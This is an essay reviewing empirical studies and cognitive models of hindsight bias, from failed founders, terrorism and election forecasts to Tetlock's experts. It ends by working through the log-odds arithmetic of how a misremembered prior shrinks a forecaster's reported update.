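Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, studied Americans who had tried to start a business and given up. Their data came from a long-running survey that had screened about 60,000 people by telephone to find people who were starting a firm. In the first interview, founders gave the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that the business would be operating in five years. Interviewers called back up to three times and asked founders who had abandoned the business what the probability of its becoming an operating business had been when they first got involved.

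Of the 542 founders whose later progress was known, 208 had quit, and 198 of those had both given a forecast and later recalled it. Their forecasts averaged 77.3%, but their recollections of those forecasts averaged 58.8%. The median forecast was 80%, and the median recollection was 50%. The two answers were given at least 11 months apart.

Ignoring direction, founders' remembered forecasts differed from their original ones by 30.4 points on average. The average drop was 18.5 points, which implies that about four-fifths of the total error was downward. The correlation between original and remembered forecasts was only 0.15, so a founder's remembered forecast was almost useless for predicting the original one. Based on the group average, a reader would guess that a founder who remembers 50% originally said about 70%, but for any one founder that guess could easily be wrong by 30 points in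 either direction.

The 18.5-point gap is hard to interpret because the two questions differed. A business that is operating in five years must have become an operating business at some point, so a consistent founder should rate becoming one at least as likely as operating in five years. On that reading, the gap understates the bias. But some founders may have taken the five-year question to ask whether the business would survive once it was running, and a person can reasonably give 77% to survival and 59% to getting started at all.

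The questions also refer to different times. Founders were already working on the business at the first interview, and the later question asked about the day they got involved. Cassar and Craig acknowledge this and argue that it makes bias harder to detect, but it could equally create the appearance of bias. Someone who began at 60% and had reached 77% by the first interview, after buying stock and talking to customers, would be remembering correctly when they later said 60%.

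Ordinary forgetting could also produce part of the drop. Most of the original forecasts were high, so people with vague memories had more room to guess too low than too high, and people who have no idea often answer 50%. A comparison with founders whose businesses did open would have helped. If they also remembered lower forecasts than they had given, that would suggest forgetting, while higher ones would suggest hindsight bias. Cassar and Craig restricted their sample to people who had quit, partly because earlier experiments suggested that unexpected failure produces more bias than unexpected success. The study is good evidence that founders misremember their forecasts, but weaker evidence that knowing the outcome is the reason.

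The founders' answers about the future bear on Fischhoff's idea that people who forget their surprises do not learn from them. After giving up, 86.4% of the founders thought another start-up of theirs would have a better chance than the last one, and 1.5% thought it would have a worse one. They put the chance of a similar start-up becoming an operating business at 61.3%, close to the 58.8% they remembered having given their own. A founder who remembers saying 59% should be less surprised by the failure, and so learn less from it, than one who knows that they said 77%.

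### Fear of terrorism

Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005), in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in late 2001, soon after the 11 September attacks, and again in late 2002. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), describes what appears to be the first round. In November 2001, its 973 respondents, aged 13 to 88, estimated the probability of five terrorism-related events, such as being injured in an attack, over the following 12 months. They also judged three routine risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime.

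A year later, people thought attacks were less likely than they had in 2001. *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), a university press release published by Medical News Today, reports that when asked to recall their 2001 forecasts, they remembered being more optimistic than they had been. Their judgments had changed in ways that fitted their experiences over the year, but they did not recognize the change. Fischhoff and colleagues also tried an intensive procedure to remove the bias, but it failed.

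This study is better evidence than the one on founders in some respects. The sample was representative, and participants recalled their forecasts about a year later, a realistic interval for someone describing how their views have changed. But it is unclear what distorted their memories. By late 2002, people knew that the year had passed without another attack on the scale of 2001, and they also had a new, lower estimate of future danger. Either could have affected what they remembered, but only the second would be present when someone changes their mind about a question that is still open.

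The researchers also heightened some participants' fear about the attacks and other participants' anger about them. As the team expected from earlier research, frightened people gave higher estimates of future risk and angry people gave lower ones. The participants made angrier also remembered their 2001 forecasts as more optimistic, and those made more fearful remembered theirs as more pessimistic. Two people who both gave a 20% risk in 2001 could therefore report different changes of mind a year later because one was angry when asked and the other was afraid.

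### Elections

For *Hindsight bias in political elections*, Blank, Fischer and Erdfelder (2003) asked people to predict each party's share of the vote before the German parliamentary election of 1998 and a state election in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2000. After each election, participants recalled their predictions. Their memories had shifted towards the results by more than in any earlier election study that used vote shares. The 2000 study included a control group to check for artefacts of the method.

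Blank and colleagues attribute the stronger effect mainly to the longer time between prediction and recall. That is plausible, but the evidence on delay is mixed. In the Nixon study, the bias seemed to grow with delay only for events that students believed had happened, although Heuer writes that it also grew for events they believed had not happened. Among the founders, the number of months between interviews made no detectable difference. Cassar and Craig suggest that the bias may already have reached its full size after 11 months.

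Vote shares are also an easier test of memory than probabilities. Parties' support changes slowly and polls appear every week, so most people's predictions are within a few points of the result, which leaves little room for memory to drift towards it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens could misremember that estimate by up to 90 points.

Two recent American studies show that party loyalty can affect the size of the error, and perhaps its direction. In *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden's win*, Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports a study that she and her colleagues did of the 2020 presidential election. The bias was larger among Republicans, who were disappointed by the result.

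The pattern in the 2024 election was more complicated. PsyPost's *Voters rewrite past election predictions to protect their political identities* reports that Donald Trump's supporters remembered predicting a much fairer election than they had predicted days earlier. They also remembered being less optimistic than they had been, while Kamala Harris's supporters remembered being more optimistic. If optimism here means expecting one's candidate to win, both errors are the opposite of hindsight bias, which would make the winners remember more confidence and the losers less. The researchers explain that the change in remembered fairness predictions supported the Trump voters' belief, after he won, that the system worked. Like the people who had misremembered their first theories about flight MH370, these voters had no official answer to check their fairness forecast against, and they remembered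 it as closer to what they now believed.

### Political experts and the end of Soviet rule

None of these participants made forecasts for a living. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from people who did, or who at least advised or commented on politics and economics, and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, describes what happened when he asked some of them to recall their forecasts.

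In 1988, Tetlock asked experts how likely it was that the Communist Party would lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In 1992 and 1993, he reminded the experts of the question and asked them to recall their original estimates. On average, they recalled a figure 31 percentage points higher than the one they had given. One expert who had said 20% remembered 70%.

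This shift is larger than the one among the founders, and the interval was longer, at four or five years. But it concerns a single outcome that surprised most specialists. If most of the original estimates were low, experts who had simply forgotten theirs and guessed something in the middle would also have recalled higher estimates than they had given. An average of 31 points is a lot for forgetting alone to explain, but we cannot tell from the Soviet question how much smaller the error would have been if the Party had stayed in power.

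### Do experts do better than novices?

Studies comparing people with more and less expertise tend to find less bias among the experts. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affects the size of the bias, and Cassar and Craig infer from this and other laboratory work that the bias shrinks with experience. They cite a 1988 study of 160 physicians by Dawson and others, in which the less experienced physicians showed significantly more bias. But they also cite field research by Golden (1992) on recall in business, where neither formal business education nor years with the organisation made a difference.

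Their own results are equally inconclusive. Founders with education beyond college misremembered less than the others, but no other factor they tested had a significant effect, including age, self-employment and already owning a small business. When researchers test several factors, one may pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

In *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 professionals who work with offenders to read written cases and rate each offender's risk of reoffending. They assigned participants to a baseline condition, a condition designed to produce hindsight bias, or one that also included a short warning about the bias. They found significant bias among the novices but not among the professionals, who were also more aware of such biases. The warning reduced the bias among novices, whereas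 Guilbault and colleagues had found no such benefit across earlier studies.

The study was too small to show that the professionals were immune. If Weber and colleagues divided the 49 evenly, each condition had about 16 people. A comparison of two groups of 16 would detect a bias only about one time in five if professionals in general have a bias of 0.39, the average in the larger literature. To show that experts differ from novices, a study must also compare the two biases directly, since one result can be significant and the other not even when the underlying effects are similar. Weber and colleagues call the study exploratory.

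Rating someone else's case is also a different task from recalling one's own forecast. A forensic psychologist may know from long practice that most risk assessments are uncertain, and so resist thinking that a reoffence was obvious. That knowledge would not help her much in remembering whether she wrote 30% or 50% two years ago. Tetlock's experts knew a great deal about the Soviet Union and still misremembered their own forecasts by 31 points.

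Heuer tested the memory of several intelligence analysts who had given numerical probabilities for events on two very different subjects. Once the outcomes were clear, he asked them to recall their estimates. He called the results "not clear-cut", though they tended to support the findings with students. He explained that such tests are rare because researchers can only check an expert's memory if the expert gave a number and everyone can agree on whether the event happened, and these conditions were seldom met at the CIA. Heuer expected the bias to be greater among foreign-affairs professionals than among students, because their careers and self-esteem depend on being thought accurate, but he had no data to support this.

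### Stakes and records

Having a lot at stake did not give the founders accurate memories. Of the 198, 182 had put their own money into the business and 82 had worked on it full time at some point. However, the study has no comparison group with less to lose. Guilbault and colleagues' meta-analysis found a smaller bias for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, which might suggest that caring about a result reduces the bias. The 2020 election study suggests the opposite for people who are disappointed. Participants in these studies were not paid for accurate recall or penalized for errors, so the studies don't directly test whether a reason to be careful would help.

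The effect of a public record is even less clear. The founders, the voters and the people questioned about terrorism had all given their forecasts to researchers, who kept them, and Tetlock's experts had taken part anonymously. Evidently, having a forecast on file with a researcher does not stop a person from misremembering it. But these people could not look up their forecasts, and they had no reason to think that anyone would hold them to what they had said. Forecasters who have published a probability under their own name can check it before saying how far they have moved, and they know that readers can check it too. After the terrorism study, Fischhoff advised consulting historical records when judging past decisions, rather than relying on memory.

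Scientists have adopted a similar safeguard, preregistration, partly because they believe it keeps them from thinking they had predicted their results all along. Blank and colleagues (2026), quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, observe that researchers have taken for granted both that they have this bias about their own predictions and that they need preregistration to protect them from it. Blank and colleagues call this idea "part of the Open Science folklore".

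## Why do people misremember what they believed?

Someone trying to recall what they forecast last year may remember the number. If they don't, they have to work out what it probably was using only what they know today. In an example from Groß and Bayen (2017), a woman guesses that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories and later learns that the answer is 66. If she can't remember her guess, she has to estimate it, and knowing the answer may draw her to something like 60.

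Learning the answer could affect either stage. It could make the 54 harder to retrieve (recollection bias) or distort how she rebuilds it (reconstruction bias). We can't tell from her reply alone which happened, and even a correct reply of 54 may be a memory or a lucky second guess. In *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, Erdfelder and Buchner (1998) designed a statistical model that separates the two biases by using many answers together.

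### Retrieving and rebuilding

Each question in a memory design yields three numbers: the original estimate, the true value and the recalled estimate. The model uses only the order of these numbers, not the distances between them. Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues (2015) explain how the model works in *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias*. If the original estimate was too low, there are five possible orders.

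| Recalled estimate | Example (original 54, true value 66) |
|---|---|
| Below the original | 50 |
| Same as the original | 54 |
| Between the original and the true value | 60 |
| Same as the true value | 66 |
| Above the true value | 70 |

Five more orders mirror these and cover original estimates that were too high. Researchers count how often each of the ten orders occurs, separately for questions whose answers people have learned and for control questions, which gives 20 counts.

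On a control question, a person has not learned the true value and retrieves their original estimate with probability r_C. Otherwise they rebuild it without influence from the true value. The rebuilt estimate may match the original or the true value by chance, each with probability h. On a question whose answer they have learned, they retrieve the original with probability r_E. If they fail, the answer distorts the rebuilt estimate with probability b. In a fraction c of the distorted cases they give the true value as their own estimate, and in the rest they give a number between the original and the truth, or one that overshoots the truth.

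Multiplying the probabilities along each route shows how the estimation works. The chance that someone gives the true value as their own original estimate is

control question: (1 − r_C) × h

answer learned: (1 − r_E) × [b × c + (1 − b) × h]

People who were never told the correct answer can only give it by luck, so researchers use the control questions to estimate the probability of a lucky hit, h. A higher rate of correct answers on the other questions suggests distortion. Researchers similarly use exact repeats of the original estimate to work out how often people retrieve it. The full model has 13 such probabilities, and researchers look for the values that make all 20 observed counts most likely. The counts come in two sets of ten, each with a known total, so only 18 can vary freely. Subtracting the 13 probabilities leaves five degrees of freedom for testing whether the model fits.

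Recollection bias is r_C minus r_E, the share of original estimates that people retrieve without learning the answers minus the share they retrieve after learning them. Coolin and her co-authors cite a review of 11 studies, covering 34 conditions, in which it averaged 0.03 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.22. On average, people who had learned the answers retrieved about three fewer original estimates in every hundred. Suppose that people retrieve 43 in a hundred without the answers and 40 with them, and that b, the probability that the answer distorts a rebuilt estimate, is 0.5. Learning the answers then prevents them from retrieving three estimates but distorts 30 of the 60 they rebuild. Only the gap of three in this example comes from the review. Coolin and colleagues accordingly describe recollection bias as a modest contributor to hindsight bias and reconstruction bias as a major one.

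Recollection bias is not always negligible. It was larger in studies that compared a group told the answers with another group. When people had to memorize the correct answers just before recalling their own, older adults showed the bias but younger adults did not. Answers to similar questions can also interfere with one another, so that learning the length of the Nile makes it harder to remember an earlier guess about the Rhine. This interference grows with the number of similar questions, so someone who has made dozens of forecasts about successive AI models may be more prone to it than someone who made one.

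The bias also depends on how recently people learned the answer. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment by Hell and others in which people recalled their estimates either immediately after learning the answers or a week later. The bias was smaller after a week, perhaps because people had begun to forget the answers. If the same is true of forecasts, the day of a result is a bad time to ask people what they had expected, because the result is still fresh in their minds.

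The model treats memory as all or nothing, so a person who recalls only that their forecast was "somewhere around 30%" counts as having forgotten it. It also assumes that estimates can fall on either side of the truth. That works for quantities, such as the number of stories Agatha Christie wrote, but once an event has happened, its probability is 100% and no forecast can have been too high. People also give probabilities in round numbers, which makes a rebuilt forecast more likely to match the original by luck. The finding that rebuilding causes most of the bias comes from studies of quantities, and is a reasonable guess for probabilities.

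### How people rebuild a lost forecast

One explanation is that people reconstruct an earlier belief by starting from what they now know and adjusting too little. Someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres tall, and has since learned that it is 324, might start at 324, move down, aware that they used to know less, and stop at 200. Fischhoff suggested this kind of anchoring in 1975. How far people adjust seems to depend on how good they think their original answers were. When Schwarz and Stahlberg told some participants that their estimates had been close to the truth, those participants later recalled estimates nearer to the truth than participants who were told that theirs had been too high or too low.

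Anchoring explains little about which facts come to mind. Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt addressed this gap with a model called selective activation and reconstructive anchoring (SARA). In SARA, a person rebuilds an estimate by searching memory for relevant facts and basing a number on the ones they find. Learning the outcome biases the search because it strengthens the links to facts that fit the outcome and serves as a cue that brings up more of them. Fischhoff's students showed a similar pattern, as those who had read of a British victory rated the officers' late caution as more relevant than the others did.

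SARA predicts that the bias depends on what else people have learned. In a 2012 experiment by Yopchick and Kim, participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and estimated how likely each side would have seemed to win to a reader who did not know the result. Those who learned that the Hutu had won and had superior discipline overestimated how likely a Hutu victory would have seemed. Those who learned that the Hutu had won and had begun by marching west showed no bias, since the direction of a march does not bring to mind reasons for winning.

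Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) proposed the RAFT model (Reconstruction After Feedback with Take The Best), which explains hindsight bias as re-inference from updated facts. The model assumes that people who cannot retrieve a judgment make it again by trying to recall the facts they based it on. It also assumes that they have meanwhile used the outcome to update those facts, especially the ones they had been unsure of or had not known. In this model, the outcome does not alter the memory of the judgment itself.

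Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *Hindsight bias*, illustrate hindsight bias with a colleague, Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the 2000 American presidential election and later remembered having picked George W. Bush. They assume that Peter considered four cues in order of how much he trusted them. The rule Take The Best goes through the cues in that order, stops at the first one on which only one candidate scores "yes", and picks that candidate.

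| Cue, most trusted first | Gore, at the time of the bet | Bush, at the time of the bet | Gore, when Peter rebuilds | Bush, when Peter rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to maintain prosperity | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Has charisma | no | unknown | no | **yes** |
| Is the sitting president | no | no | no | no |
| Belongs to the governing party | yes | no | yes | no |

When Peter made the bet, only the last cue separated the candidates, and it led him to choose Gore. After Bush won, Peter came to think that Bush had charisma, something he had no view on before. When he reconstructed his choice, he used the same rule as before, but this time it stopped at charisma, so he "remembered" choosing Bush. He could have made this mistake without trying to look clever.

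Hoffrage and his co-authors tested the RAFT model in two studies. People's knowledge had shifted towards the outcome, as RAFT requires, and the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which the bias or its reverse occurred. Helping people to recall what they had known also reduced the bias, as one would expect if it comes from changes in the remembered facts rather than in the remembered number. But the researchers designed RAFT for choices between two alternatives, not for forecasts such as 30%, so it can explain how an altered fact could change a remembered forecast but not by how much.

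Hertwig and his colleagues also simulated the model on a computer and found less bias when the simulated people started with more knowledge. This held even when that knowledge was false, because a false belief leaves no gap for the outcome to fill. The simulations match Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's finding that people familiar with a task show less bias. However, Roese and Vohs point out that a later meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, which had more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no such relation. The effect of prior knowledge that RAFT explains may therefore not exist.

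### Learning about other things

If people rebuild forecasts from updated knowledge, they should misremember an estimate after learning anything relevant to it, even if they don't learn the answer. *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* (Kreis, 2025) describes two experiments on country populations that tested this, which Kreis published with Groß, Blank and Pachur in 2023. In one, people estimated populations, learned the true figures and recalled their estimates. They then estimated populations again, including those of countries they had not yet seen. The estimates they recalled had shifted towards the true figures, and their estimates for the new countries had improved. Someone who finds out that Ethiopia has nearly 129 million people, not 40 million, learns something about how populous countries can be and can use it to estimate other populations.

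The true figures might have caused the false memories and the better estimates separately. To test this, the other experiment used the same design as the poster on populations and film budgets, but asked people to estimate the populations of new countries at the end. People who had seen figures for different countries, and so misremembered their first estimates, also made better new estimates, but people who thought the numbers were film budgets did not.

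Kreis and her colleagues repeated this experiment in 2025 with the sugar content of foods, which most people know better than they know populations. They preregistered the study and recruited 300 people, who first estimated the sugar in a range of foods. One group then saw the correct values for those foods, and a second saw the correct values for other foods. A third saw the same numbers as the first, labelled as the longitudes of European cities, and a fourth read an unrelated text. Everyone then recalled their estimates and estimated the sugar in a set of new foods. As before, the recalled and new estimates both moved closer to the truth in the two groups that had seen sugar values. Neither moved in the other two groups.

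The results with longitudes and film budgets count against the crudest form of anchoring, in which any number on the screen pulls the answer towards it, but not against anchoring on one's present opinion, because people who learn about other foods also form new opinions about the first ones. In both sets of experiments, recalled estimates were further from the truth than estimates for new items. Kreis takes this as a sign that something besides updated knowledge affects recall, such as people reflecting on how accurate they had been. But recalled estimates would also lie, on average, between the original and current ones if people anchored on their current estimate and adjusted, or if they remembered some of their original estimates exactly and rebuilt the rest from scratch. The averages cannot distinguish these possibilities.

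### A useful process and a wrong answer

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer call hindsight bias a by-product of an adaptive process, and Kreis draws the same conclusion from her experiments. Keeping one's knowledge current is useful, and storing every outdated version of it would be wasteful. On this view, people misremember their estimates because they have learned something. Participants in the experiments on populations and sugar did become better estimators while misremembering their original estimates.

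That is good evidence against the claim that hindsight bias always prevents learning. But the remembered number can still be wrong, and a reported update depends on it. Kreis accepts that the bias may still do harm when learning requires people to notice how uncertain they had been, or how far their judgment was from the outcome. Forecasters who want to know whether they react too strongly to news need to learn in this way. There is also some evidence linking the bias to poorer decisions. Roese and Vohs cite a study in which investment bankers who showed more hindsight bias earned less, although this correlation can't show that the bias reduced their earnings.

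The experiments on populations and sugar also gave people true facts. A mistaken or misleading report should distort memory just as well if people believe it. Bernstein and colleagues report from two studies that the bias disappears when experimenters discredit the answer they gave participants. People seem to rebuild a forecast from whatever they currently believe, which fits the participants who changed their minds about flight MH370 while the plane was still missing.

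### How someone puts the question

Conversation may also contribute to distorted memories, which the accounts so far explain only by what happens in one person's mind. In the experiment with the chemically treated hurricane, people could set the outcome aside when the wording signalled that they should. About two weeks later, 64 of the 90 participants answered once more, with instructions to respond as they had without the outcome. They now gave the outcome a probability of 63% in scenarios where their last answer in the first session had taken it into account, and 54% where that answer had left it out. They had known the outcome of both kinds of scenario for two weeks, so knowledge alone does not explain the gap. They seem to have returned to whatever they said last.

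Participants who were confident in their memory still showed hindsight bias. Those who said they remembered their earlier responses exactly assigned the actual outcome a probability about 13 points higher than those who just recognized the scenario. Only 36 answers fall in the "exactly" category, and some of these participants may have correctly remembered an answer they gave after being shown the outcome. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster who says in an interview "I was at 35%" may later remember the interview rather than the original forecast.

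### Surprise

A very surprising outcome can reverse the bias. When Yopchick and Kim told participants that the Tutsi had won although the Hutu were better disciplined, participants underestimated how likely uninformed readers found a Tutsi victory. SARA can explain this, because the fact about discipline brings to mind other reasons to expect a Hutu victory.

Calvillo and Gomes (2011) found the same reversal with animations of traffic, some of which ended in a crash. Some participants stopped the animation as soon as they were certain a crash was coming. Others, who had already seen the ending, judged when a first-time viewer would stop it. They showed no bias for unsurprising crashes, but they expected first-time viewers to see moderately surprising crashes coming earlier than those viewers actually did, and very surprising ones later.

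The psychologist Mark Pezzo explains this pattern by distinguishing the surprise people feel at first from the surprise that remains after they have tried to make sense of the outcome. An expected outcome produces little bias. If an outcome is unexpected but people find an explanation, it comes to seem predictable. If they find none, they conclude that they could never have known. Some evidence suggests that this search takes effort. Nestler, Blank and von Collani asked people to hold either two or eight digits in mind during the task, and only those holding two digits showed the bias. But people had to hold the digits both while learning the answer and while recalling their original one, so the load may have disrupted either step.

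The evidence for reversal comes mainly from hypothetical designs. In the Nixon study, students recalled their own forecasts, and they mostly forgot having been surprised. This is compatible with Pezzo's account, since the students had weeks or months to find explanations. If the reversal extends to memory, a forecaster who is still baffled by a result would remember too low a prior, and so report too large an update. A forecaster who has since read convincing explanations would be more likely to err the other way.

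### Motives

Wanting to feel or look better can also affect what people say they foresaw, but studies have found effects in both directions. Some find more hindsight bias after a bad outcome. Tykocinski found that Israelis who had supported the losing candidate for prime minister in 1999 overestimated how probable the result had been, and did so more than the winner's supporters. She suggests that people dull their disappointment by deciding that they never had a chance. Others find less. Mark and Mellor (1991) found that laid-off workers saw the lay-offs as less foreseeable than did colleagues who had kept their jobs or other local residents. Thinking so may spare them the thought that they should have prepared.

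Roese and Vohs offer two ways to reconcile these results. People who had some control over an event may deny they could have foreseen it, to avoid blame, while bystanders such as voters may claim they knew, to look clever. Alternatively, a bad outcome may make people feel it was inevitable and also deny they had seen it coming. Both suggestions concern how inevitable or foreseeable an event seems more than memory for a number. One study did ask people to recall their forecasts of the effects of introducing the euro, a year after they made them. Supporters of the currency showed more hindsight bias for good economic developments than for bad ones.

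People in these studies had reasons to avoid blame or disappointment. Forecasters may have a different motive, because a large update looks open-minded to people who admire those who change their minds. This would encourage forecasters to remember a prior far from their current view, which is the opposite of what hindsight bias does. None of the studies of motive described here measures this effect.

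### Remedies as tests

Bernstein and colleagues list several studies, beginning with one by Fischhoff in 1977, in which people showed hindsight bias even though they had been warned about it and asked to avoid it. If the bias came from carelessness, a warning should reduce it. The finding fits better with the idea that people rebuild their forecasts from knowledge that has already changed. They would know to correct for the outcome, but could not tell which of their present beliefs it had altered, or by how much.

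Giving reasons for other outcomes works better. In a 1988 experiment described by Roese and Vohs, Arkes and colleagues gave clinicians a patient's symptoms, several competing diagnoses and the diagnosis that had proved correct. Some clinicians also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been right. They showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Slovic and Fischhoff had reduced the bias in a similar way in 1977. The result supports SARA and accounts based on making sense of an outcome, since writing down a reason for a rejected diagnosis reminds clinicians of facts that knowing the outcome had led them to overlook.

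Thinking of more ways an event could have turned out differently can increase hindsight bias. In experiments by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), and in others by Sanna and Schwarz, people who had to think of ten alternatives showed more bias than people who had to think of two. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible. When people had to explain what had actually happened, giving ten reasons produced less bias than giving two. The effect vanished when the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room.

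RAFT and SARA have trouble explaining this. Both models describe which facts people use, and ten contrary reasons bring more contrary facts to mind than two. Neither accounts for how hard it felt to find them. The feeling of ease must also play a part, at least in judgments of whether an outcome was foreseeable, where Roese and Vohs think it matters most. They recommend stopping at two or three alternatives.

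Imagining that a match could have gone the other way tends to reduce hindsight bias. But imagining that a player would have won if she had trained harder can increase it, because this also explains why she lost. A forecaster who reviews a missed forecast by listing the signs they should have noticed may therefore become more confident that the outcome was predictable.

People can also take steps against the bias before they learn the outcome. Hell and his co-authors found less bias among people who had given reasons for their original estimates, which probably made those estimates easier to remember. Kreis suggests writing down the assumptions behind an estimate before any correction comes, though she notes that researchers have not yet tested this.

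## What does a misremembered prior do to a reported update?

When people reconstruct an earlier forecast, the result tends to lie between their original forecast and their present view, as Fischhoff and Beyth expected. The remembered prior then already reflects some of the evidence, so the reported update leaves out that part of the change.

A forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance, then sees a piece of evidence and raises the estimate to 40%. Nobody yet knows whether the claim is true. When asked about the change, the forecaster remembers starting at 20%. In the dated forecasts, the odds rose from 1/9 to 2/3, so the evidence had a likelihood ratio of 6 if the forecaster weighed it correctly and learned nothing else in the meantime. With the remembered 20%, the odds rise from 1/4 to 2/3, which implies a ratio of only about 2.7.

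### How much of the update goes missing

Likelihood ratios multiply odds, which makes it awkward to say how far a memory has drifted from one forecast towards another. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds, taken here to base 2 so that each doubling of the odds adds 1. Even odds have log-odds of 0, odds of 2 have log-odds of 1, and odds of 1/4 have log-odds of −2. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 adds 2.585 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point.

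| Forecast | Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1/9 | −3.170 |
| Remembered | 20% | 1/4 | −2.000 |
| Current | 40% | 2/3 | −0.585 |

Write A for the log-odds of the original forecast, B for those of the current one and R for those of the remembered one. If the remembered prior lies a fraction w of the way from A to B, then

R = A + w(B − A)

and the reported update is

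B − R = (B − A) − w(B − A) = (1 − w)(B − A).

B − A is the recorded update, so the reported update is (1 − w) times the recorded one. In the example, the remembered prior has moved 1.170 of the 2.585 units, so w is about 0.45 and the reported update is about 55% of the recorded one. The likelihood ratio implied by memory is the recorded ratio raised to the power 1 − w, which in the example is 6^0.55, or about 2.7.

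With perfect recall, w is 0. If people believe they have always held their current view, w is 1 and the reported update is zero, however far they have moved. The formula works the same way for evidence that lowers a forecast. But it only describes an error after the fact, and w may differ between people or between occasions for the same person.

The average estimates of a technical failure on flight MH370 (21% originally, 41% as remembered, 50% as current opinion) give a very rough value of w for an open question. In log-odds, 41% lies about 0.7 of the way from 21% to 50%, so a change that multiplied the odds by 3.8 would appear to have multiplied them by only 1.4. This calculation treats the averages of two different groups as one person's forecasts, so it can't be used to correct an individual's memory.

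### Counting the same evidence twice

The forecaster remembers the wrong prior, but it is consistent with the current forecast. Multiplying the remembered odds of 1/4 by the implied ratio of 2.7 gives odds of about 2/3, or a probability of 40%, which is what the forecast should be. A misremembered prior does no harm to the current forecast as long as nobody recalculates the forecast.

Suppose the forecaster then reads a careful and correct analysis, which concludes that the evidence was six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The forecaster decides to redo the update properly, starts from the remembered 20%, multiplies odds of 1/4 by 6 and gets 3/2, or 60%. The correct figure is still 40%. The remembered odds were already 2.25 times the original ones because the evidence had influenced the memory. Multiplying by 6 again brings the total to 13.5. (Fischhoff's students,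 on average, gave an ending about twice the odds once they had read that it happened, so a factor of 2.25 is not extravagant.)

The error can compound. If the forecaster now believes 60% and memory again drifts 45% of the way towards the current belief, the remembered prior rises to about 27%, and recalculating gives 68%. With further rounds, the belief levels off near 75%. Few people would repeat the calculation so often, but someone who brings up the same old result in every discussion, and lets it move them each time, is doing something similar.

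Some writers argue that it is reasonable to raise your estimate of your own prior after learning that something is true. *Only fools avoid hindsight bias*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses commentators who said in 2024 that they had long worried that Joe Biden was too old to campaign. It argues that people are often unsure how likely they thought something was, and that if they trust their own judgment, they should expect to have been more confident of things that turn out to be true. By analogy, you might guess that a man thinks there is a 60% chance his brother likes broccoli. If you then learn that the brother does like it, you should raise your guess of the man's estimate, because people tend to know such things about their brothers.

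The mathematics behind this is short. If X is the unknown prior and e is the event, then

estimate of X after learning e = earlier estimate of X + Cov(X, e) / probability of e.

The covariance Cov(X, e) is positive if the prior X tends to be higher when e is true. So anyone who is unsure of their prior, and thinks it is positively related to the truth, should revise their estimate of it upwards on learning e. The essay adds that this doesn't show that people revise by the right amount, and that they should not revise at all if they know exactly what their prior was.

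Commenters objected that a person who named a number has that number as a definite prior. They are right about reported updates, which depend on what the forecaster said, so a forecaster who wrote down 10% had a prior of 10%. The essay's argument is stronger for someone who has forgotten the number or never gave one. But it cannot fully explain why students in the Nixon study mostly erred upwards for events they believed had happened, because ideal guesses would have erred downwards about as often.

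### What listeners can infer

A listener who hears "I was at 20% and now I'm at 40%" may use the statement to judge how strong the evidence is. The reported change implies a likelihood ratio of 2.7, which would raise a listener's prior of 5% to 12%, whereas the true ratio of 6 would raise it to 24%. The speaker's faulty memory has made the listener's forecast too low, although the speaker's current forecast is correct.

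The listener would need to know w to correct for hindsight bias. The table shows what the same statement would mean for different values of w.

| Share of the update that memory has absorbed (w) | Original forecast | True likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 7.1 |
| 0.75 | 1% | 51 |

An honest speaker could say "20%, now 40%" in every row. The larger w is, the more the answer depends on its exact value, so a listener who doesn't know w can conclude only that, if the speaker has hindsight bias, the evidence was stronger than the report suggests.

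Hindsight bias pulls the remembered prior towards the current forecast, which makes the reported update smaller than the real one. (A memory could overshoot the current forecast, but the speaker would then report a move in the wrong direction.) This gives listeners a reason to doubt statements such as "I expected this" or "That barely moved me", but hindsight bias cannot by itself explain an exaggerated claim that "This changed my mind a great deal". If someone says they went from 10% to 40%, and hindsight bias is the only thing affecting their memory, they really started below 10% and moved further than they claim. Exaggerating the move would require a different error, one that pushes the remembered prior away from the current forecast.

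Speakers sometimes remember their prior as further from their current belief than it was, so listeners should not adjust every reported update upward. Suppose a speaker started at 20%, is now at 40%, and remembers starting at 10%. The evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but the speaker's statement implies a ratio of 6, and a listener who corrects for hindsight bias will estimate an even higher one.

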